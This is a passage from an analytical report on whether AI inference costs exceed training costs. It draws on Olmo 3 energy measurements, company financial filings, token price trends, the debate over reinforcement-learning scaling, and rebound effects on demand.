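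The point at which inference costs overtake training costs also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip machine. A service that mostly reads long documents would therefore process more tokens before reaching that point than one that writes long chains of reasoning.

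### How long a model stays in use

The 64 days are a long time in this industry. DeepSeek released an updated model, V3-0324, in March 2025, about three months after the original. If the original had handled the same traffic from its first day until then, inference would have overtaken training in dollars but not in FLOP.

However, a developer can sometimes replace a model without paying for pretraining again. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same number of training tokens and GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3-0324 as DeepSeek gave for the original V3, which suggests that both versions came from one pretraining run. If so, the traffic of both should count towards the same break-even volume. Post-training the original V3 took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about $10,000, so an update of similar size would cost as much as three hours of serving.

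A developer pays to train each model only once, but it has to keep training new models to stay competitive. If it trains each one from scratch, it needs more traffic for inference costs to overtake training costs. *FLOP-Efficient Training* includes the number of training cycles per year in its break-even condition. With f cycles a year, each model has 365/f days to process three times its training tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this takes 123 billion tokens a day with one new model a year, and 370 billion with three. DeepSeek's 434 billion a day would be enough in both cases, but few services have that much traffic.

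### What counts as training

The calculations so far count only the final training run. Training costs could also include failed runs, small experiments, synthetic data and models the developer never released. The list of costs that a comparison includes is called its lifecycle boundary.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give an unusually complete account of these costs for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons first. The researchers measured each GPU's power several times a second, then multiplied it by about 2.1 to cover the rest of the server, cooling and other overheads.

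Not counting synthetic data, development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, and the final runs took the remaining 1.49 million. Pretraining had the lowest development share, at 68.5%, because its final runs are so large. The share was above 91% in every later stage, since a short final run often followed a long search for the right data and settings. In an earlier study of models with a simpler training process, the development share was about 50%.

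The energy totals show how much the boundary matters. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that every answer takes 2 watt-hours.

| What counts as training | Energy | Answers to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model | 1.6 GWh | 0.8 billion |
| All final runs in the family | 1.9 GWh | 1.0 billion |
| Final runs and development | 10.3 GWh | 5.1 billion |
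| Final runs, development and synthetic data | 12.3 GWh | 6.1 billion |

Moving from the narrowest boundary to the widest raises the break-even volume by a factor of 7.6. But training and inference have to use the same boundary, so if training includes the whole family, inference should include the answers from all four models. Experiments are also hard to assign to a single model. Some of what the researchers learned will help with later models, and Olmo 3 benefited from work on earlier ones that is not included in the 12.3 GWh.

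Olmo 3 comes from a research institute, so development's share could be different at a commercial company. But estimates from company accounts suggest that final training runs are a similarly small part of research spending at three large AI companies.

Most published figures count much less of the compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the released Indian-language model and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experiments. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 2,472 including failed attempts.

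*The environmental impact of ICT* also uses a narrow boundary, counting only the final training run. It compares ChatGPT's energy use in mid-2025 with an estimated 7,200 MWh for training GPT-4, and concludes that ten days of queries use more energy than training did. If OpenAI's total development energy exceeded its final run by the same factor as Olmo 3's, about 6.3, queries would take about two months to use as much energy as development. The comparison also mixes models, because by then most ChatGPT queries went to GPT-4's successors, which took energy to train too. Still, two months is short enough that inference would probably overtake training for a service of that size even with a wide boundary.

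### Text that a model generates during training

Some of the energy in the Olmo 3 total went to generating text for reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic training data. This counts as inference if we classify costs by the kind of computation, but as training if we classify them by purpose.

Training a reasoning model requires generating much more text. After the stages that both versions share, post-training used 98 MWh for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and 5.7 MWh for the Instruct model, a 17-fold difference. Generating attempts for the Think model to learn from took 87% of the 98 MWh. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and some reached the limit of 32,768. The GPUs that updated the model's parameters were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for new attempts.

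These attempts account for only about 5% of the final run's 1.6 GWh, because pretraining uses so much energy. A FLOP count would make their share look even smaller. The training software processed about 18.7 billion tokens of attempts. At 2N FLOP to write each token and 6N to learn from it, this took about 0.4% as much arithmetic as pretraining, but reinforcement learning used 7% as much energy. The true gap may be smaller, because the model may also have written attempts that the software discarded, but the software would have had to discard a great many to close the gap.

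Generation's share of reinforcement learning time depends mainly on output length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% to 91% of the time with an output limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), generation took 49% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on prompts and output lengths modelled on real traffic, and 58% with longer outputs. For a team that adapts an existing model, generation can be the largest use of compute. Generating text took roughly 70% of the CantoneseLLM team's GPU-hours and all other training took 327 GPU-hours, excluding failed attempts and the original model's pretraining.

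Morrison and colleagues describe the generation stage of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". It needs the same hardware as inference, so someone who designs chips or plans a data centre should count it as inference. But in a break-even calculation it belongs with training, because the developer pays for it before anyone uses the model, and the cost doesn't depend on how many questions the model later answers.

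Whether generation and synthetic data count as training or inference can change the result a great deal. If the generation stage drew the same power per GPU in experiments as in the final runs, it used about 1.1 GWh across the whole Olmo 3 project. Synthetic data used another 2.0 GWh. Together they account for about a quarter of the 12.3 GWh total. If they count as training, users' questions would have to consume 12.3 GWh before inference caught up. If they count as inference, training used 9.1 GWh and inference has already used 3.2 GWh, so users' questions would need to consume only about 5.9 GWh.

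Estimates that combine several sources can also count this text twice or leave it out. A training total usually includes the attempts generated during reinforcement learning, and a measurement of all the inference in a company's data centres could include them again. The report on the Indian-language model leaves out the computation used to translate the model's training data. Developers could avoid both problems by listing the text they generate for training separately.

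## What company accounts say about the split

Olmo 3's energy records cover one family of models from a research institute. No commercial developer has published anything as detailed, but accounts and press reports show roughly what several companies spend on research and on serving users. By these figures, inference often costs more than the final training runs but less than all the computing that goes into research.

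### Final runs as a share of research spending

Company accounts may give a total for research computing, but not the cost of each training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that cost for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Olmo 3's final runs took about 18% of GPU-hours, which is within the same range.

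MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the FLOP count of each released model and calculated

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

They assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. Under those assumptions, the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the earlier Llama 3 70B example could cost from $7.6 million to $35 million. They also matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for research months before releasing a model.

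The estimates are therefore rough. Each of the 50,000 simulations used the same utilisation and price for all models, so errors in those two numbers do not average out. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation excludes the cost of training the video models but still includes the cost of the research behind them. Even at 23.5%, more than three-quarters of the spending would have gone to work other than final training runs.

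Z.ai's research total covers only rented computing, not the company's own machines, so final runs' true share of the total may be lower. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to test it, especially since one video model accounts for much of the difference.

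### Inference against final runs and against all research

The table compares each company's spending on inference with its spending on final training runs and on all research computing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) takes OpenAI's inference spending from a press report. The inference and research figures for the other companies come from Epoch AI. The cost of the final training runs is the research total multiplied by Denain and Wu's percentage.

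| Company and period | Inference | Final runs | All research compute | Inference / final runs | Inference / research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.4 billion | $480 million | $5 billion | 5.0 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | no estimate | $4.1 billion | no estimate | 0.66 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $32 million | $142 million | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $23 million | $183 million | 0.4 | 0.05 |

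In 2024, OpenAI spent five times as much on inference as on final training runs, but about half as much as on all research computing. Whether inference cost more than training therefore depends on what "training" includes. If final runs made up a share of Anthropic's research computing between OpenAI's share and MiniMax's, Anthropic's inference cost roughly three to seven times as much as those runs, but a third less than all its research computing.

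MiniMax's ratio of 1.2 is too close to one to show whether inference or the final training runs cost more, because the cost of those runs is uncertain. Epoch AI also gives two figures for the company's research computing that are hard to reconcile, $142 million for three quarters of 2025 and $141 million for four quarters. Z.ai spent so little on inference that its final training runs alone probably cost more.

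Anthropic's numbers are less certain than those in the Chinese companies' filings because they come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025. Epoch AI took a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion and treated the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. If that 60% also included other costs, such as customer support, the cost of inference would be lower.

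### OpenAI's audited accounts

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. The figures include how much OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing, under each heading.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
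| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what a company sells, so it is the natural place to look for inference spending. In 2025 it equaled 39% of research and development spending, up from 34% in 2024. But cost of revenue was closer to a pure computing bill than research and development, which includes researchers' pay. Microsoft received 81% of cost of revenue and only 55% of research and development spending.

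Counting only payments to Microsoft, which excludes salaries, OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its research and development spending. OpenAI also reportedly gave Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues note that standard accounting rules would include this payment in cost of revenue. If the $6.05 billion cost of revenue does include it, only about $3.4 billion went to computing, a third of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research.

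Neither figure necessarily includes the computing for free ChatGPT users. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's total inference spending in 2025 at about $8.8 billion, with 40% to 50% of it for free users. That total is more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, so either the estimate is too high or OpenAI records some inference elsewhere. Without the $2.6 billion for Microsoft's share of revenue, cost of revenue would be $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying users. OpenAI would then be recording most of the computing for free users under another heading.

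Before the audited figures appeared, Sevilla and colleagues guessed that OpenAI counted the cost of computing for free users as sales and marketing, since free access is its main way of advertising its products. Sales and marketing spending rose fivefold between 2024 and 2025, which fits that guess. But OpenAI paid Microsoft only $527 million under that heading, so if the guess is right, other suppliers provided most of the computing for free users.

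Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference, after giving research the larger share in 2024. This estimate conflicts with the audited accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported total of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2025, so an even split would put about $8.2 billion toward research. The accounts list $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft alone under research and development.

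The numbers would be consistent if about $3 billion of the payments OpenAI labelled research had actually paid for serving free users. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely refers to training, in which case inference took at most 35% of the $16.3 billion. The cloud total could also be too low. Without a breakdown from OpenAI, inference's share of its 2025 computing could plausibly be from a quarter to a little over half.

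### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Sacra, an investment research company, puts the third-quarter figure at $9.863 billion and notes that the expense covers more than serving customers.

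| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion | about $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.334 billion | $8.945 billion | $9.863 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Research computing therefore cost more than $4.5 billion, and serving customers cost less than $3.0 billion by that estimate.

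Inference's share of Anthropic's computing appears to have fallen from about 40% in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, to below 33% in the first half of 2026, even though revenue grew 14-fold in a year. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 looks sound. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months, including about $2.0 billion in the third quarter, so it would have had to spend only $2.4 billion in the fourth to reach that total.

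The fall in inference's share is less certain than the total, because the two splits may count different things. The 2025 figures imply serving cost 60% of revenue, while Downing's report implies less than 19% in the first half of 2026. Higher prices or better use of chips could explain part of that drop, but "serving customers" may leave out free users, and the 2025 figure may include costs other than computing.

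Some of the computing that Anthropic counts as research is technically also inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that research done by AI used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in one week of July. If that week was typical, and research made up two-thirds of the first-half computing bill, AI-driven research cost about $700 million. Counting all of it as inference would raise inference's share of the bill from a third to about 41%. The increase would be smaller if the 12% also includes experiments the AI ran.

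Anthropic's spending on computing also rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter. It reached 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), up from 48% in the second quarter by Sacra's figures. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost more than its usual supply. Spending can therefore change with the price of chips as well as the number a company uses. If a developer buys expensive short-term capacity mainly to meet a surge in demand, inference will take a larger share of its spending than of its chips.

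### Matching research to the models it produced

Annual totals understate inference's share of a model's lifetime cost when spending on new models is rising quickly, as the earlier example of fourfold growth showed. Spending at the largest developers is growing about that fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts growth in total compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

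OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was more than twice its cost of revenue that year, but its 2025 cost of revenue, $7.50 billion, was almost equal to its 2024 research spending, $7.81 billion. For computing alone, OpenAI spent an estimated $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, 1.8 times the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. At Anthropic, serving customers in the first half of 2026 may have cost more than all of its computing a year earlier, if the share was close to the one-third limit.

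However, a year may be too long a gap for models that developers replace within months. Sevilla and colleagues compared costs over the life of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference in those four months and about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. They assumed that research and development cost $15 billion in all of 2025, but the audited total was $19.18 billion. Scaling their $5 billion estimate to the audited total gives about $6.4 billion.

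By that comparison, inference cost 20% to 40% less than research, but the comparison is rough. The inference figure covers everything OpenAI offered at the time, including older models, while the research figure includes salaries. Sevilla and colleagues also chose to start counting in April, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3. Including the research that went into o3 would raise GPT-5's estimated development cost, while assigning some of the later work to future models would lower it.

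The gap between the annual and lagged comparisons should narrow if research spending stops growing so quickly, but there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If OpenAI spent half of that on inference, the $25 billion would be about three times its estimated inference spending in 2025, even though inference's share of the budget would not have risen.

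### Companies that only run models

A company that downloads an open model and sells access to it pays for inference but not for training the model. A business that buys answers through an API also sees only a charge for use, although part of the price pays for research. According to Downing's account of the prospectus, for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than 19 cents on computing for customers and more than 27 cents on computing for research. A survey of buyers could therefore show nearly all AI spending going to inference, even though the company selling to them spends more on computing for research than for customers.

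Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from those sales and did not pay for the computing, so the cost did not appear in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that this use could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own computing capacity. If OpenAI split its own capacity evenly between training and inference, including the full quarter would raise inference's share from 50% to 60%.

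Anthropic accounts for similar sales differently. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the computing. That computing made up roughly 10% of its total in 2025. Anthropic's reported spending therefore covers more of its models' use than OpenAI's does. Yet Anthropic appears to devote a smaller share of its computing to inference, which makes the difference between the two companies harder to explain.

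The inference shares discussed earlier, 60% at Google and 80% to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon, cover machine learning in general, not spending by developers of frontier language models. Many cloud customers run models without training large ones, so the inference share could be high for them and much lower for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Inference could take most of the industry's computing power even if the leading developers use only half of theirs for it. Epoch AI's central estimates give OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI the combined computing power of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of over 13 million by then, so the five used less than half of the world's supply. If they used 47% of it and devoted half of that to inference, while everyone else devoted 80% of theirs, inference would take about 66% of the total.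 If everyone else devoted only 50%, inference would take 50% of the total. The industry's share therefore depends largely on companies whose use of chips is even less well documented.

Adding up company accounts would not give a reliable industry total either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, which pay for the chips and electricity. A total that included both the developers' bills and the cloud companies' costs would count that computing twice.

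## Falling prices and growing use

Developers' spending on inference has risen steeply even though many token prices have fallen. Both can happen at once because "the cost of AI" can mean at least four things:

- **Price per token:** what a customer pays for a given amount of text.
- **Cost of fixed performance:** the least a customer can pay to reach a given score or complete a given task.
- **Cost per task at the frontier:** what it costs to do the hardest work that the best current models can manage.
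- **Total spending:** the cost of everything customers run.

Suppose a company uses AI for routine tasks and for a few tasks that only the best model can do. A year later, tokens cost half as much, and a better-trained model does the routine tasks with a fifth as many. The best model can now take on projects that no model could do before, each using a million tokens.

| | First year | Second year |
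|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Cost per routine task | 20 cents (20,000 tokens) | 2 cents (4,000 tokens) |
| Cost per frontier task | $1 (100,000 tokens) | $5 (1 million tokens) |
| Routine tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Frontier tasks | 100 | 200 |
| Total spending | $300 | $1,100 |

Routine work has become ten times cheaper, but the bill has nearly quadrupled, and 91% of it pays for the new projects.

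The research firm Gartner also forecasts that the inference cost of an agent's workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, because more capable agents will use more tokens, and often more expensive ones (Davison, 2026, *AI inference costs set to soar*). The cost of any one task could still fall rapidly, since the forecast is about increasingly ambitious work.

### The cost of a fixed result

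Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% per quarter. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over about three years. Because they measured cost per question, a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper even at the same price per token.

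For example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. (Roodman and Bye call it o3, but the model released then was o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for 0.04 cents. The price fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, but prices tend to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16–19-fold on mathematics.

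The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. Since GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in total cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

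Other estimates vary widely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but it tracked the price per token and so did not account for the longer outputs of reasoning models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that cost-of-pass, a measure from Erol and colleagues, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on the 2024 AIME.

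*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in list prices per token. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a typical model already on sale fell by only 7% a year. Most improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so Zhu also used a regression to estimate the price at constant capability. This estimated price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, but did not fall between January and July 2026.

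A fall of 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale and leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a decline. The token counts for that test all came from July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to earlier months as well. The test also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu concludes that it can't check Epoch AI's result.

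Zhu's work raises doubt about any estimate based on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test showed a pattern consistent with their questions having leaked into training data. Excluding those six reduced the estimated decline from 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that included zero. If cheap new models do better on familiar benchmarks than on customers' work, the 13-fold figure is too high for that work. Epoch AI acknowledges the related problem that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

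### Ord's argument about reasoning

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning (RL) improves models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs. RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but most of the improvement depended on chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, which make every use more expensive.

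Ord then compared the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL compute, and matching the gain from 3 times as much inference compute would take about 10 times as much. Ord found roughly the same pattern in o3's training curve and in comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5.

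Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) took little extra compute while RL was a small part of training. If RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they already were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. The preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, which makes this argument, concludes that most future gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

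Whether that makes more RL a bad investment depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a model costs T to train, half of it for RL, and I to run over its life. Using ten times as much RL adds 4.5T to the cost, and generating three times as many tokens adds 2I. The two bring the same improvement by Ord's exchange rate, so RL is cheaper if inference costs more than 2.25 times as much as training. OpenAI's inference spending in 2024 was about five times the cost of its final training runs, which would favour RL. But inference spending was half the cost of all research computing, so longer outputs would be cheaper if spending on experiments had to grow as fast as spending on the final run.

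### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepts much of this in its February 2026 reply. It agrees that when a model can solve a problem by reasoning for longer, more inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than more RL. It also agrees that RL makes harder tasks possible largely through longer outputs, which are expensive at first.

The reply's main objection is that the high cost is temporary. Smaller models come to match larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips and serving software improve. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The decline could slow, according to the reply, because a model below some minimum size may never be a capable general agent.

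Epoch AI also considers Ord's evidence on RL thin. OpenAI's charts contain few data points, and the company removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one smaller-scale study, a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training budget.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree largely because they mean different costs. Ord describes the cost of advancing the frontier, while Epoch AI describes how the cost of a capability changes after a model first reaches it. A company that keeps giving its models the same work will see its costs fall, but one that always moves on to the hardest work possible may pay more per task every year. The later 13-fold estimate supports Epoch AI's claim that the cost of a given capability is temporary, but it provides little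 evidence about the cost of the next one.

The two sides disagree about how much additional RL can improve a model that writes the same number of tokens. Later models give some evidence against Ord's prediction. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra while reasoning less. But OpenAI hasn't said how much of that gain came from RL, and better pretraining could have had the same effect. The FrontierMath comparison is similarly ambiguous because GPT-5.2's higher token price may mean it is a larger model. Settling the question would require published training curves that show RL compute, output length and accuracy together.

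### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it. This rebound effect offsets some or all of the saving. If use grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the 19th century. Commentators on AI often use the term instead to mean that lower prices lead to higher spending.

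Lower token prices can lead to extra use, which cancels some of the saving. Measuring this rebound requires an estimate of how much use would have grown without the price cut. Suppose the price of a token falls by 40% and total spending stays the same, so use has risen by 67%. If the price cut caused all the extra use, the rebound cancelled the entire saving. If use would have grown by 30% anyway because models improved, spending without the rebound would have been 130% of its original level at the old price and 78% at the new one. Actual spending is 100%, so the rebound cancelled 22 points of the 52-point saving, or 42%.

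Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes usage growing faster than computing costs are falling as a "Classic Jevons Paradox". Rising spending and falling costs are not enough to establish a Jevons paradox, because usage could have grown without the lower costs. The article doesn't separate that growth from the growth that lower costs caused.

### Demand and capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text Nvidia's newest chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length that long agent sessions can easily reach. Epoch AI put possible demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, which the chips could easily meet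 if prompts were short but might fall far below if prompts were long.

Capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers, was growing about tenfold. Unless providers had idle chips or moved some over from research, the computing needed per token must have been falling about threefold a year. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor measure of demand for a model of fixed size. Epoch AI also points out that prices changed over the period and that nobody outside the companies knows which models processed the tokens.

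The gap may have narrowed since. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The capacity measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot for long prompts.

Usage limits are more direct evidence of a shortage. In the spring, Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Axios reported that paying customers also faced outages. When a company limits use this way, the number of tokens it serves understates demand at the current price.

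### Lower prices or better models

Falling token prices don't easily explain the shortage in the first half of 2026. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Ramp's index peaked in late February and that a broader index from the data company Silicon Data peaked in late May. Zhu's capability-adjusted index didn't fall in those months. *Ways to think about token pricing* attributes the shortage to one use, software development, in which AI had suddenly become a product that many customers wanted. If that is right, new capabilities were the main cause of the shortage.

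Other growth also seems to have little to do with token prices. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, and these researchers presumably don't pay list prices. Epoch AI also found that near-daily use of AI among the wider public had more than doubled. People who use free services or pay a fixed subscription don't pay for each extra token, so a cut in API prices gives them no direct reason to use more.

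Prices fell sharply in the second half of the year, which makes it a better test of the rebound effect. By late October, Ramp's index was 48% below its peak and Silicon Data's was down 54%. Businesses on Ramp used more tokens in August and September, but their token spending stayed flat. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that this spending rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. Extra use therefore roughly cancelled the saving from cheaper tokens, but there was little sign of the large rise in spending that a strong Jevons paradox would predict.

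Even this comparison probably overstates the rebound, for two reasons besides the growth that would have happened anyway. First, part of the fall in price came from customers switching to cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that frontier models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies steered employees towards mid-priced models. Second, agents reread a lot of cached text, which raises the token count while lowering the average price. In the earlier example of a 50-turn agent, caching made the average input token 86% cheaper than the list price, so a company that moved from short chats to agents could seem to be responding to a price cut even if list prices hadn't changed.

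Ramp's customers may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with flat spending unless most of the growth came in July or from customers outside Ramp's data. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

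Cheap tokens don't seem to have led these businesses to run large numbers of agents around the clock. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as card spending does. Agents may still do much of the work, but people appear to start and supervise them.

The effects of price and capability on use can't be fully separated. Few companies will use an agent that fixes a software bug for $50, but at $1 it is effectively a new product. In a survey, the resulting growth might appear to come from a new capability, even though a model could already do the work a year earlier at a price few would pay.

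The effect of a price cut on total computing also depends on why the price fell. If providers halve the price because each token takes half as much computing, and customers then use twice as many tokens, total computing stays the same. But if providers halve it by accepting lower profits, doubling use also doubles the computing and, on the same hardware, roughly doubles the electricity. Both kinds of cut probably occurred in 2026. Serving became more efficient, Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cost of renting GPUs rose over the year while token prices fell.

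## Energy, carbon and water

Most measurements of an answer's energy use start with the graphics processor, because it reports how much power it draws. Multiplying power by time gives energy, so a chip that draws 600 watts for six seconds uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour (Wh). But the server's ordinary processors and memory, the spare servers the provider keeps on for busy periods, and the building's cooling also use energy. Two careful measurements of the same model can differ several-fold because one covers only the chip and the other covers the whole building.

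### From the chip to the building

Data-centre operators express the energy for cooling and power conversion as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing takes another 0.2 for the building. The energy per answer is then

(energy of active servers + energy of idle servers) × PUE / number of answers.

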